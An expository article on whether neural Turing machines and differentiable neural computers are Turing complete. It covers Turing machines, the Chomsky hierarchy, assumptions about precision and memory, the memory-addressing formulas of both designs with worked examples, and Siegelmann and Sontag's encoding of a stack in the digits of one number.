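# Computational limits of neural Turing machines, differentiable neural computers and other networks with external memory

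## Turing machines, memory limits and what "Turing complete" means

A neural Turing machine (NTM) is a neural network that reads from and writes to a separate memory and learns from examples how to use it. Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka of Google DeepMind introduced the design in *Neural Turing Machines* (2014). In 2016 a larger group that included them introduced an improved version, the differentiable neural computer (DNC). Both designs are inspired by the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The question is whether such a network, with the right weights, can carry out every computation that a Turing machine can.

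A network is Turing complete if it can compute anything a Turing machine can. Published answers differ on whether NTMs and DNCs are Turing complete, but they are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how many digits a number may have and how much memory the network may use. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, count NTMs among the networks that are Turing complete. Chung and Siegelmann (2021), in *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, write that NTMs and DNCs are not Turing complete if their numbers have bounded precision. Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2023), in *On the Tensor Representation and Algebraic Homomorphism*, write that both designs "in their current form" are not Turing complete.

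### The Turing machine

Alan Turing described the machine in 1936 as an idealisation of a person who calculates by following fixed rules. It has a tape of cells, each holding one symbol from a finite alphabet, and a head that stands over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step the head reads the symbol in its cell. For each combination of symbol and state, a fixed table gives the symbol to write, the direction in which the head moves (one cell left or right) and the next state. The machine halts when it enters a final state. The tape is unlimited, so a head that moves past the written part always finds a blank cell.

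The configuration of a machine is everything that determines its next steps. Chung and Siegelmann write it as a state, a left tape and a right tape. The left tape starts under the head and runs leftwards, and the right tape starts one cell to the right of the head and runs rightwards. Both list the symbol nearest the head first and omit the endless blanks. A step changes the tapes only at their front ends. The machine first replaces the first symbol of the left tape. If the head then moves left, the new symbol moves to the front of the right tape. If the head moves right, the first symbol of the right tape moves to the front of the left tape.

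For example, a Turing machine can add one to a binary number. It starts in a state called "carry", with its head on the last digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0, moves left and stays in "carry". If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1, moves left and enters the final state, "done". It turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve) in three steps.

| Steps taken | State | Left tape, from the head outwards | Right tape, from the head outwards | Whole tape |
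|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | carry | 1 1 0 1 | empty | 1011 |
| 1 | carry | 1 0 1 | 0 | 1010 |
| 2 | carry | 0 1 | 0 0 | 1000 |
| 3 | done | 1 | 1 0 0 | 1100 |

The same rules work for a number with four digits or four million digits. The table of rules is finite and never changes, while the tape supplies as many cells as the computation needs. At any moment the machine has used only finitely many cells, so its memory is unbounded but not infinite.

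A universal Turing machine can reproduce the computation of any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine and its input on the tape. Chung and Siegelmann use a universal machine with only six states and four tape symbols. A system is Turing complete if it can simulate every Turing machine on every input, given whatever resources the claim assumes, and it can do this if it can simulate one universal machine. Pérez and colleagues apply the term to a class of networks, which is Turing complete when the class as a whole can do exactly what Turing machines can do.

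Mali and colleagues use "Turing complete" in a nonstandard way, to mean that a machine computes "some operations" of a Turing machine. They call the stronger property "Turing equivalence". A pocket calculator would be Turing complete by their definition, and so would an NTM, so their claim that NTMs are not Turing complete makes sense only under the standard definition.

### Two stacks make one tape

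A stack is memory that a machine can access only at the top. The machine can push a new symbol onto the stack or pop the top symbol off. To reach a lower symbol, it must first pop everything above it.

The left and right tapes of a configuration are two stacks with their tops at the head. In the first step of the addition above, the machine pops a 1 from the left stack and pushes a 0 onto the right one. To move right, the machine pops the symbol under the head, pushes its replacement onto the left stack, then pops a symbol from the right stack and pushes it onto the left. An empty stack counts as a blank cell. A finite set of rules with two unlimited stacks can therefore imitate any Turing machine step by step. A Turing machine can also keep the contents of any number of stacks on its tape, so adding a third stack does not let the machine compute anything more.

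*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, a set of lecture notes by Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), states the result as a theorem and uses it to prove that certain neural networks are Turing complete. One stack is not enough because a machine that stores its tape on a stack has to pop symbols to move back past them, and without a second stack to hold them, those symbols are lost.

### Machines with less memory

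Theorists compare weaker machines by the languages they recognise. A language here is any set of strings, such as all strings of correctly matched brackets, and a machine recognises it if it accepts every string in the set and no others.

A finite automaton has a fixed number of configurations. In its usual form, its only memory is its current state. It reads the input once from left to right, updates its state at each symbol, and accepts if it ends in an accepting state. For example, an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can recognise strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's, a property called parity. It switches state at every a and ignores every b.

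A finite automaton cannot check whether brackets match if they can be nested to any depth. Suppose an automaton has 100 states and reads, in separate runs, strings of 0 to 100 opening brackets. There are 101 runs but only 100 states, so at least two runs, say those with 40 and 70 brackets, must end in the same state. If 40 closing brackets follow in each, the automaton must accept both strings or reject both, even though the first is balanced and the second still has 30 brackets open. Adding states only increases the number of opening brackets needed to cause this error.

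A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with one unlimited stack. It can check whether brackets match by pushing every opening bracket, popping one at every closing bracket, checking that the two are of the same kind, and accepting if the stack is empty at the end. It cannot recognize the language of strings written twice in a row, such as abcabc, because the second half must be compared with the first in first-in, first-out order. After the first half, the stack holds abc with c on top, but the next input symbol is a, and the automaton can reach the stored a only by discarding the c and the b. Copying a sequence, one of the tasks in *Neural Turing Machines*, requires the same order. A Swiss German construction that Cotterell and colleagues discuss also requires it, because a series of objects precedes a series of verbs and the pairs cross instead of nesting.

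A space-bounded Turing machine may use only a limited number of tape cells. If that limit grows in proportion to the input's length, the machine can recognise repeated strings. For example, to check abc#abc, where # separates the two halves, it crosses off the first symbol and records it in its state. It then moves to the first uncrossed symbol after the marker, checks that the two match, crosses off the second, and returns for the next pair. It uses only the cells that the input occupies.

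Such a machine still cannot recognise the set of all descriptions of Turing machines that eventually halt. With s states, g tape symbols and n cells, it has at most s × n × gⁿ configurations. If it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a configuration and will loop forever, so we can always determine its answer by waiting long enough. A machine that recognised the set would therefore give us a procedure for deciding whether any given Turing machine halts, and Turing proved that no such procedure exists.

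A machine loses much more power if its number of cells is fixed regardless of the input. For example, a machine with six states, four symbols and ten cells has at most 6 × 10 × 4¹⁰ configurations, or about 63 million. If it receives its input from outside, one symbol at a time, it is a large finite automaton, and the argument about brackets applies to it with 63 million in place of 100.

*Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) arranges these machines by the Chomsky hierarchy, a sequence of language classes. Each class in the table contains those above it.

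| Class of languages | Machine that recognises it | A language in the class | A language outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton | Even number of a's | Matched brackets |
| Deterministic context-free | Pushdown automaton that never guesses | Matched brackets | Some a's, then either as many b's or twice as many |
| Context-free | Pushdown automaton that may guess | Some a's, then either as many b's or twice as many | A string repeated twice |
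| Context-sensitive | Turing machine that may guess, with tape in proportion to the input | A string repeated twice | Descriptions of machines that halt |
| Recursively enumerable | Any Turing machine | Descriptions of machines that halt | Descriptions of machines that never halt |

Guessing, which theorists call nondeterminism, means that the rules may allow several next steps and the machine accepts if any sequence of choices leads to acceptance. The language in the second and third rows shows why this is useful. When the b's begin, a pushdown automaton has to pop either one a for every b or one a for every two b's, and the input so far doesn't indicate which. An automaton that can guess tries both. Guessing doesn't let finite automata or unrestricted Turing machines recognize any more languages, although a finite automaton without guessing may need exponentially more states.

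Recognition in the last row is one-sided. A Turing machine can accept every description of a halting machine by running the described machine until it stops, but it runs forever on descriptions of machines that never halt.

Not every kind of memory fits this hierarchy. Merrill also describes counter automata, which store whole numbers instead of a stack. Two counters are enough to recognise a run of a's followed by equally long runs of b's and c's, which no pushdown automaton can do. But counter automata can't check whether brackets of two or more kinds are correctly nested, because the number of values the counters can take grows only polynomially with input length, while the number of bracket sequences to tell apart grows exponentially.

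### Recurrent networks as machines

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. In the simplest version the update is

hₜ = σ(U hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ + b),

where hₜ is the hidden state after step t, xₜ is the current input symbol written as a list of numbers, U and V are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and σ is a simple function applied to each number. A common choice of σ in proofs leaves numbers between 0 and 1 alone, turns anything lower into 0 and turns anything higher into 1. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the network runs.

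A recurrent network's old hidden state and the new symbol determine its new hidden state, as in a finite automaton, but the network can have infinitely many states. Cotterell and colleagues give the example of a network with two numbers, one of which goes up by one at every word like "great" and the other at every word like "awful". Its hidden state is a pair of counts, and there is no largest count. On a real computer the counts are limited, because a network of d numbers with p binary digits each has at most 2^(pd) hidden states. Cotterell and colleagues therefore conclude that every network run in practice is at most a finite automaton.

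An NTM adds an external memory to a network of this kind, which then serves as the controller and selects what to read and write. The memory can be made larger without adding trained weights. The NTM's configuration consists of the controller's hidden state, the memory contents and the current read and write locations. Graves and colleagues chose the name "by analogy to Turing's enrichment of finite-state machines by an infinite memory tape". The analogy is about how the parts are arranged and does not establish what an NTM can compute.

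### Precision, memory size and computing time

What such a network can compute depends on three resources, so a claim about its computing power has a definite meaning only if it specifies all three.

Precision is the number of digits each number in the network can have. Bounded precision fixes this limit in advance, regardless of the input's length. Unbounded precision allows as many digits as the computation needs, but always finitely many, so a single number can hold the contents of an entire tape. Infinite precision allows numbers with endless digits. Merrill notes that networks with arbitrary real numbers as weights could solve problems that no Turing machine can, such as the halting problem, because a single weight can then contain an infinite amount of information.

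Whether the transformer, the network design behind current language models, is Turing complete depends on the precision of its numbers. Pérez and colleagues proved that it is Turing complete with arbitrary precision, while *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that it is not with fixed precision.

Memory size is the number of places where the network can store numbers. It may be fixed, grow with the length of the input, or grow during the computation whenever the network needs more. Memory that grows only with the input is still limited. Pérez and colleagues discuss this limit for the Neural GPU, whose number of memory cells is proportional to the length of its input. A user can add cells by padding the input with dummy symbols, but nobody can work out beforehand how many cells an arbitrary computation will need.

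A network can store more symbols by using either more precise neurons or more neurons. Chung and Siegelmann show that a network whose neurons store p symbols each needs a number of neurons proportional to F/p to hold a tape of F symbols. An unlimited tape therefore requires neurons with unlimited precision, an unlimited number of neurons, or a separate memory that grows.

Computing time is the number of steps the network may take. A network running in real time takes a fixed number of steps for each input symbol and none after the last. Recurrent networks normally run this way in practice, which rules out much of what a Turing machine does. For example, a two-stack machine that receives its input one symbol at a time has to push the whole input onto one stack and then shift it to the other before it can start again from the beginning. Most of that shifting happens after the input has ended.

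The phrase "linear time" can mislead for the same reason. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks can be Turing complete. They used "linear time" to mean time proportional to the running time of the simulated machine, which, as Merrill points out, can be far greater than the input length.

The conflicting statements about NTMs rest on different assumptions about these limits. Pérez and colleagues allow arbitrary precision and an unlimited number of steps. Chung and Siegelmann assume bounded precision and a fixed-size memory bank, which limits the network to the power of a space-bounded Turing machine.

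### What a network can compute and what it can learn

All of these results concern expressivity, meaning whether some setting of the weights makes the network perform a computation. Whether training finds such a setting is a separate question, called learnability. Training normally means gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error on the examples. The distinction was part of the reason for building NTMs. Graves and colleagues acknowledged that recurrent networks could already simulate any procedure, "*if* properly wired", and added an external memory to make procedures easier to learn. Pérez and colleagues also note that Turing completeness does not guarantee that a network can learn algorithms in practice. In *Neural Computers* (2026), Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues aim for a network whose internal state takes over the work of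 a whole computer. Turing completeness is only one of their four requirements, which also include being programmable and behaving consistently until someone reprograms it.

Merrill gives a reason to expect a wide gap between what a network can compute and what it can learn where proofs rely on unbounded precision. If one number encodes a whole tape, a tiny change in a weight scrambles the encoding. The weights that work therefore occupy a very narrow region of all possible settings, and gradient descent is unlikely to find it. This argument is informal, but it fits what researchers know about the minima that gradient descent tends to find.

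Learning is hard even for finite automata, the weakest machines in the hierarchy. An automaton that fits any finite set of labelled examples is easy to build, because it can store them all, but it will not generalise to new strings. The smallest automaton that fits has a better chance of generalising. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding it is NP-hard, which means that no one knows an efficient method that works in every case.

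Turing completeness and trainability can require different designs. Chung and Siegelmann achieve Turing completeness at bounded precision with stacks that grow, but each push or pop either happens or does not. Gradient descent can only adjust quantities that vary continuously, so it cannot train these stacks directly, and how to train them remains an open question. The NTM's designers prioritized trainability, so they made reads and writes continuous by spreading each one in varying amounts across a fixed-size memory.

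## How the neural Turing machine and the differentiable neural computer use memory

An NTM's memory is a table of numbers with N rows and W columns. A Turing machine's head reads or writes one cell at a time, but an NTM's head can act on several rows at once. It does this with a weighting, a list of N numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which gives each row's share in a read or a write. In a memory with four rows, the weighting (0, 0, 1, 0) selects only the third row, and (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) divides the operation equally between the second and third rows.

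Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, write a whole step of an NTM as one function:

(yₜ, hₜ, Mₜ, Aʳₜ, Aʷₜ, rₜ) = NTM(xₜ, hₜ₋₁, Mₜ₋₁, Aʳₜ₋₁, Aʷₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁).

Here xₜ and yₜ are the input and output at step t, hₜ is the controller's hidden state, Mₜ is the memory, Aʳₜ and Aʷₜ are the weightings of the read and write heads, and rₜ is what the read heads return. At each step, the controller combines the new input with the previous read result and outputs a set of control numbers for each head. The heads use these numbers to update their weightings. The write heads then change the memory, the read heads read from the changed memory, and the network computes its output from hₜ and rₜ.

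### How a head finds its rows

A head can look for a row by its content. The controller outputs a key k, a list of W numbers, and the head compares it with every row by cosine similarity:

K(k, M(i)) = k · M(i) / (|k| |M(i)|).

The result is 1 if the key and the row point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A positive number β, the key strength, determines how far the best match outweighs the others in the content weighting wᶜ:

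wᶜ(i) = exp(β K(k, M(i))) / Σⱼ exp(β K(k, M(j))).

The head then mixes this weighting with its own weighting from the previous step. A gate g between 0 and 1 sets the proportions:

wᵍ = g wᶜ + (1 − g) wₜ₋₁.

The head moves to the rows that match the key when g is near 1, and stays where it was regardless of the key when g is near 0.

Next comes a shift. The controller outputs a shift weighting s, which divides a total of 1 among the allowed moves, such as one row back, no move and one row forward. The shifted weighting is

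w̃(i) = Σⱼ wᵍ(j) s(i − j),

where i − j is taken modulo N. With the rows numbered from 0 to N − 1, one row forward from row N − 1 is therefore row 0.

A shift weighting that is not concentrated on a single move blurs the head's position. *Neural Turing Machines* gives the example of shares 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for the three moves, which spread a head from one row over three. To counteract the blur, the head raises every share to a power γ of at least 1 and rescales the results so that they again add up to 1:

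w(i) = w̃(i)^γ / Σⱼ w̃(j)^γ.

Searching by content is convenient because a head can retrieve a whole row from an approximate piece of its data. It works poorly when the content is arbitrary. A procedure that multiplies x by y has to find both numbers whatever their values are, so it needs their addresses. Content search could in principle handle every case if each row contained its own address, but Graves, Wayne and Danihelka found that some forms of generalisation in their experiments depended on built-in shifts. With both content search and shifts, a head can jump to a matching row, jump to the row next to a match, or ignore the key and advance from its last position, much as a Turing machine's head moves by one cell.

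### Erasing, adding and reading

A write has two parts. The controller outputs an erase vector e, with W numbers between 0 and 1, and an add vector a, also with W numbers. The write head first scales down the old contents of each row and then adds the new ones:

M̃(i) = Mₜ₋₁(i) ∘ (1 − w(i) e),

Mₜ(i) = M̃(i) + w(i) a,

where ∘ multiplies two lists number by number. If the head's weight is 1 on one row and every erase number is 1, the write replaces that row completely and leaves the others alone, as a Turing machine replaces a symbol. If the erase numbers are near 0, successive additions pile up, so a single number in a row can serve as a counter for as long as it has enough digits. With several write heads, all the erasures come before all the additions, and the order of the heads makes no difference.

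A read returns the average of the rows under the read head's weighting:

rₜ = Σᵢ w(i) Mₜ(i).

In this example, the memory has four rows of two numbers each, and the write head was entirely on row 1 at the previous step. The controller outputs the key (0, −1) with strength 3 and a gate of 0.9. Its shift weighting gives 0.9 to moving one row forward and 0.1 to staying in place, and the sharpening power is 2. The erase vector is (1, 1) and the add vector is (0.5, 0.5).

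| Row | Memory before | Content weighting | After mixing | After the shift | After sharpening | Memory after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.739 | 0.956 | (0.522, 0.478) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0.002 | 0.102 | 0.047 | 0.004 | (0.002, 0.998) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.096 | 0.016 | (−0.976, 0.008) |
| 3 | (0, −1) | 0.907 | 0.817 | 0.118 | 0.024 | (0.012, −0.963) |

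The key matches row 3 exactly, so row 3 gets most of the content weighting. Mixing leaves a tenth of the head's weighting on row 1, its old position. The shift then moves the largest share from row 3 around to row 0. Sharpening squares every share and rescales it, which raises row 0's share from 0.739 to 0.956. The write puts roughly (0.5, 0.5) into row 0 and slightly alters the other three rows. A read head with the same weighting would return (0.484, 0.437). Greater key strength and sharpening would bring that closer to (0.5, 0.5).

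### A ring of rows instead of a tape

Unlike a Turing machine's endless tape, an NTM's memory has a fixed number of rows, N, and a head that keeps moving forward returns to its starting row after N moves. If it writes at every step, it then begins to overwrite its earliest data. This happened in the copying experiment in *Neural Turing Machines* when a sequence exceeded the 128 rows of memory.

The controller has no output that adds a row to the memory. Faria and Candido Junior note that the number of rows, N, can be adjusted to the size of the problem. The formulas work for any N, but the person running the network has to supply the value. Changing N also changes which row wraps around to the first, so a network that relies on this wrapping may behave differently in a larger memory.

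The same trained weights can be used with any number of memory rows, N, because no control signal's length depends on N. With three allowed shifts, a read head needs W numbers for its key, three for the shift weighting and one each for the key strength, gate and sharpening power, or 26 in total when W is 20. A write head needs the same 26 plus another 40 for its erase and add vectors.

A recurrent network without external memory needs more hidden units to store more, and its number of weights grows with the square of the number of hidden units. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka compared an NTM with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used recurrent network, on the copying task. The NTM with a feedforward controller (one without a hidden state) had 17,162 trained weights and a memory of 128 rows of 20 numbers, while the LSTM had 1,352,969 weights.

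Whether the number of trained parameters is independent of N depends on how the network is initialized. Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, point out that the NTM's specification does not define the initial memory contents, weightings or read result. Learning the initial contents adds N × W parameters, or 2,560 for a memory of 128 by 20. Collier and Beel filled their memory with a small constant, which adds no parameters, but learned the initial weightings, which adds N parameters per head. Faria and Candido Junior start every head on the first row, so the initial weightings don't have to be learned either.

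In another variant, the number of trained parameters grows with the memory by design. Gulcehre, Chandar and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Continuous and Discrete Addressing Schemes*, criticise the NTM's shifts for treating memory as a line of equally spaced cells. They give each row a trained address vector that stays constant while the network runs, so that the network can learn other ways to move through memory. Enlarging the memory therefore takes more than changing N, because each new row needs its own trained address.

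### How the DNC allocates memory

The DNC keeps the NTM's content search and its erase-and-add writes, but replaces shifts between neighbouring rows with records of which rows are in use and the order in which it wrote to them. Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, explain that they made the change because the NTM had difficulty managing memory. An NTM stores a sequence in a block of consecutive rows, but has no mechanism to prevent blocks from overlapping. It also cannot mark rows as free for reuse, which matters when it processes a long sequence.

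The DNC gives each row a usage between 0 and 1, starting at 0. A write raises the usage of the rows it touches, and a read can lower it. The controller outputs a free gate f for every read head, also between 0 and 1. A gate near 1 releases the rows that the head read at the previous step. The share of row i that the gates leave in use is

ψ(i) = Πₕ (1 − fₕ wʳₕ(i)),

where wʳₕ is the previous weighting of read head h and Π multiplies the terms for all the read heads. The new usage is

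uₜ(i) = [uₜ₋₁(i) + wʷ(i) − uₜ₋₁(i) wʷ(i)] ψ(i),

where wʷ is the previous write weighting. The bracket raises usage towards 1 after a write and can never exceed 1. For example, two writes with weight 0.9 take an empty row to 0.9 and then to 0.99. If a read head was entirely on the row and its free gate is 1, the row's usage falls to 0.

To find space for new data, the DNC sorts the rows from lowest to highest usage. The sorted list is the free list, and φ(j) denotes the row in its j-th place. The allocation weighting a gives most weight to the rows at the top of the list:

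a(φ(j)) = (1 − u(φ(j))) × u(φ(1)) × … × u(φ(j − 1)).

Suppose that rows 0 to 3 have usages 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.1. Row 3 is first on the free list and receives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Row 1 is next and receives (1 − 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.05, and the two full rows receive nothing. The shares add up to 0.95. In general, they add up to 1 minus the product of all the usages, so the total is 1 if any row is completely free. If every usage is 1, the whole allocation weighting is 0.

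Sorting is the only operation here that does not vary smoothly, because two rows can abruptly swap places in the list. Graves and colleagues ignore these jumps when they compute gradients because the jumps did not seem to affect learning. Google's *addressing.py* (2017), part of the released DNC program, also blocks gradients from passing through the write weightings in the usage formula.

The controller can write to newly allocated rows or to rows that match a key. An allocation gate gᵃ sets the balance between them and a write gate gʷ scales the whole write:

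wʷ = gʷ [gᵃ a + (1 − gᵃ) cʷ],

where cʷ is the content weighting for writing. With gʷ at 0 the memory stays as it is. The shares in a DNC weighting may add up to less than 1, and the missing part has no effect on any row.

When every usage is 1, the allocation term vanishes. The DNC can still overwrite a row it finds by content, or free some rows and allocate them again. Wayne and Graves (2016), in *Differentiable neural computers*, compare freeing rows to how an ordinary computer reallocates memory it no longer needs. Reuse lets a DNC with few rows process a long input if it needs only a little of the input at any time. It doesn't help a computation that still needs all its stored data, because it doesn't increase how much the DNC can hold at once.

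Freeing a row also leaves its contents in place. Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness Control*, show how this can cause errors in a content search. Suppose the network has to store and repeat several sequences, and tags the first row of each so that it can find the beginning. After it frees the rows of one sequence and stores another, a search for the tag may match both the old row and the new one. Csordás and Schmidhuber fix this by multiplying the contents of each row by ψ(i), so that freeing a row also wipes it.

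### Temporal links and read modes

An NTM can recover the order of its writes only while it moves through consecutive rows. If the write head uses a key to jump elsewhere, nothing in memory connects the data before the jump with the data after it. Such jumps are normal in a DNC because the next free row it allocates may be anywhere, so the DNC needs a separate record of the order of its writes.

This record is the temporal link matrix L, a table with N rows and N columns. The entry L(i, j) is close to 1 if row i was the next one written after row j, and close to 0 otherwise. To update it, the DNC also keeps a precedence weighting p, which shows where the last write went:

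pₜ = (1 − Σᵢ wʷ(i)) pₜ₋₁ + wʷ,

Lₜ(i, j) = (1 − wʷ(i) − wʷ(j)) Lₜ₋₁(i, j) + wʷ(i) pₜ₋₁(j).

In these two formulas, wʷ is the current write weighting. The entries of L that link a row to itself are always 0. If the DNC writes nothing at a step, p and L do not change, so the links connect successive writes even when many steps separate them.

For example, suppose that a DNC with four rows writes to row 2, then row 0, then row 3, each time with its full weight on one row. These writes set L(0, 2) and L(3, 0) to 1, which records the order 2, 0, 3. Another write to row 0 deletes both links, because both involve row 0, and sets L(0, 3) to 1, which records that row 0 now follows row 3. The matrix describes only the most recent write to each row.

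A read head can follow the links in either direction. Multiplying L by its previous weighting gives a forward weighting f, which moves the head to the rows written next. Swapping the rows and columns of L before multiplying gives a backward weighting b. The controller combines these with a content weighting c by means of three read modes, π₁, π₂ and π₃, that add up to 1:

wʳ = π₁ b + π₂ c + π₃ f.

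A DNC writes before it does the content search for a read, so it can retrieve data stored in the same step. If π₃ is close to 1 at every step, the head reads a sequence in the order it was written, wherever its rows are in memory. The DNC uses this method instead of moving through neighbouring rows as the NTM does, although imprecise writes gradually blur the links.

The full link matrix takes a lot of storage and computation because it has an entry for every pair of memory rows. The largest memories in Graves and colleagues' experiments had 512 rows, so the full matrix had 262,144 entries. Graves and colleagues also describe an approximation that keeps at most K entries in each row and column, and they found K = 8 sufficient in practice regardless of memory size. With 512 rows, that leaves at most 4,096 nonzero entries.

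As in the NTM, the number of trained weights need not depend on N. At each step, the controller of a DNC with R read heads and rows of W numbers sends the memory WR + 3W + 5R + 3 numbers, or 88 when R = 1 and W = 20. The number of usages and links grows with N, but the network records these values during a run rather than learning them in training.

### Everything that changes during a run

Each network's configuration consists of the quantities that carry over from one step to the next. The table shows how many there are for a memory with 128 rows of 20 numbers, one read head and one write head.

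| Quantity | Numbers in the NTM | Numbers in the DNC |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's hidden state | Depends on the controller | Depends on the controller |
| Memory, N × W | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| Read weighting, N | 128 | 128 |
| Write weighting, N | 128 | 128 |
| Usage, N | None | 128 |
| Precedence weighting, N | None | 128 |
| Temporal links, N × N | None | 16,384 |

The previous read result also passes to the next step, but it adds no information because the memory and the read weighting determine it. The DNC recomputes its free list and allocation weighting from the usages at every step. Apart from the controller, the NTM in the table therefore carries 2,816 numbers from step to step, and the DNC carries 19,456. Most of the DNC's numbers represent the order of its data rather than the data themselves.

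A feedforward controller keeps no state between steps, so it adds nothing to the configuration. *Neural Turing Machines* notes that it can imitate a recurrent controller by reading and writing the same memory row at every step, using that row as its hidden state. The number of read heads limits what a feedforward controller can do in one step. With one read head it can transform only one stored row, and it needs two to combine two rows. A recurrent controller can avoid this limit by keeping the result of an earlier read in its hidden state.

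With N fixed, both networks have a fixed list of numbers, so only additional digits could give them further storage.

### What the designers said about computing power

In 2014 Graves, Wayne and Danihelka proposed external memory to make algorithmic tasks simpler in practice, not to make neural networks more powerful in principle. They cited Siegelmann and Sontag's proof that recurrent networks can be Turing complete without external memory, under assumptions that include unbounded precision. Under those assumptions, a suitable recurrent controller could do the whole computation in its hidden state and leave the neural Turing machine's memory unused.

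Graves and colleagues, who designed the DNC, also gave practical reasons for separating memory from computation. They observe that an ordinary neural network mixes the two in its weights and the activity of its neurons. It cannot allocate new storage when a task needs more, and it does not easily learn a procedure that works regardless of the values of its variables. A separate memory lets the controller apply one procedure to different data by changing the address it reads from.

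"Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory" (2016) calls the DNC's memory "external" because its size does not affect the network's behaviour "as long as the memory is not filled to capacity". A trained DNC can therefore use a larger memory without retraining, and the paper suggests that adding rows automatically could in principle make the memory unbounded. The DNC trained in the paper had a fixed number of rows during each run. Neither this paper nor "Neural Turing Machines" (2014) proves a theorem about what its network can compute.

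## Proofs that assume unlimited precision

Siegelmann and Sontag's proofs that recurrent networks can be Turing complete store the whole tape in a few numbers. The network in *Turing computability with neural nets* (1991) needed almost 100,000 neurons and stored the tape in unary, which made it exponentially slower than the machine it simulated. The network in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992; journal version 1995) stored the tape in digits instead and needed 1,058 neurons. It takes four steps for each step of the Turing machine, plus a number of steps proportional to the input's length.

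The network in these proofs has a fixed number of neurons and no external memory. Its neurons follow the update formula for simple recurrent networks, with the σ that clips every result to the range from 0 to 1. They can multiply values by constants, add them up and clip the result, but they cannot multiply two neurons' values together. Jordan Pollack had described a universal network that did multiply neurons' values together, and conjectured that universality required it. Siegelmann and Sontag's proof refutes the conjecture.

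### A tape in the digits of one number

The network stores the left and right tapes as two stacks, each encoded as a number between 0 and 1. The first digit after the point represents the symbol on top of the stack, the second the symbol below it, and so on. Siegelmann and Sontag used stacks of 0s and 1s and wrote them in base 4, with the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. Chung and Siegelmann extended the encoding to a tape alphabet Γ of any size. They numbered the |Γ| symbols 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 2|Γ| − 1, and used these numbers as digits in base 2|Γ|.

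The unused even digits leave gaps between the numbers that represent different top symbols. With four symbols, the base is 8. Every stack with a 3 on top lies between 3/8 and 4/8, and every stack with a 5 on top lies between 5/8 and 6/8, whatever is underneath. A neuron whose output rises from 0 to 1 across the gap can distinguish the two cases. If the code used every digit, 0.3777… and 0.4000… could be arbitrarily close, and no neuron with fixed weights could always separate a top digit of 3 from a top digit of 4.

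A stack of symbols y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, with y₁ on top, becomes the number

s = Σᵢ yᵢ / (2|Γ|)ⁱ + 1 / ((2|Γ|)ⁿ (2|Γ| − 1)).

The last term stands for the endless blanks beyond the written part of the tape. The blank is symbol 1, so the blanks are an endless row of 1s. Chung and Siegelmann's example is the stack (3, 5, 7, 3, 5), which in base 8 becomes

s = 3/8 + 5/8² + 7/8³ + 3/8⁴ + 5/8⁵ + 1/(8⁵ × 7) ≈ 0.467686.

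To read the top symbol, the network computes σ(8s − 2), σ(8s − 4) and σ(8s − 6). Here 8s is about 3.741, so the three values are 1, 0 and 0. Doubling their sum and adding 1 always gives the top symbol, in this case 3. The other stack operations shift the digits by multiplying or dividing by 8, and change the top digit by adding or subtracting.

| Operation | Calculation | Result | Result in base 8 |
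|---|---|---|---|
| None | s | 0.467686 | 0.35735111… |
| Pop the 3 | 8s − 3 | 0.741490 | 0.5735111… |
| Push a 7 | s/8 + 7/8 | 0.933461 | 0.735735111… |
| Replace the 3 with a 7 | s − 3/8 + 7/8 | 0.967686 | 0.75735111… |

All of these operations are affine, meaning they only multiply by constants and add. A blank tape is 0.111… in base 8, or 1/7, and popping a blank gives 8 × 1/7 − 1, which is again 1/7. The network therefore always finds another blank, however far it moves past the written part of the tape. In Siegelmann and Sontag's original encoding, an empty stack is 0, and the network tests for it separately with σ(4s).

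### Three network steps for each machine step

The Turing machine's rules determine whether the network pushes or pops. The network cannot multiply a result by a yes-or-no decision, so it computes the results for both directions and sets the wrong one to 0. Suppose m is 1 if the head moves right and 0 if it moves left. In the example, σ(8(s − 3/8 − m)) is the popped stack when m is 0. When m is 1, the value in the brackets is negative, so σ returns 0. The network then adds the two results to get the correct new stack.

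Chung and Siegelmann's Theorem 1 states that for every Turing machine there is a network that reproduces each machine step in exactly three of its own steps. *Supplementary for Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung and Siegelmann, 2021) constructs the weights. Suppose the machine reads the 3 in the example, writes 7 and moves left, with only blanks on the right tape.

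In the first network step, "entry" neurons detect the combination of state and symbol. Each combination has its own entry neuron except the last, which applies when all the entry neurons are 0. The combination determines the new state, the symbol to write and the direction. In the second step, the state neurons take on the code of the new state, and temporary neurons compute the new tapes. The left tape becomes 0.741490, as in the table, and the right tape becomes (1/7)/8 + 7/8, or about 0.892857. In the third step, the tape neurons receive these values and the readout neurons show the new top symbols, 5 on the left and 7 on the right. Two "stage" neurons track which of the three steps comes next.

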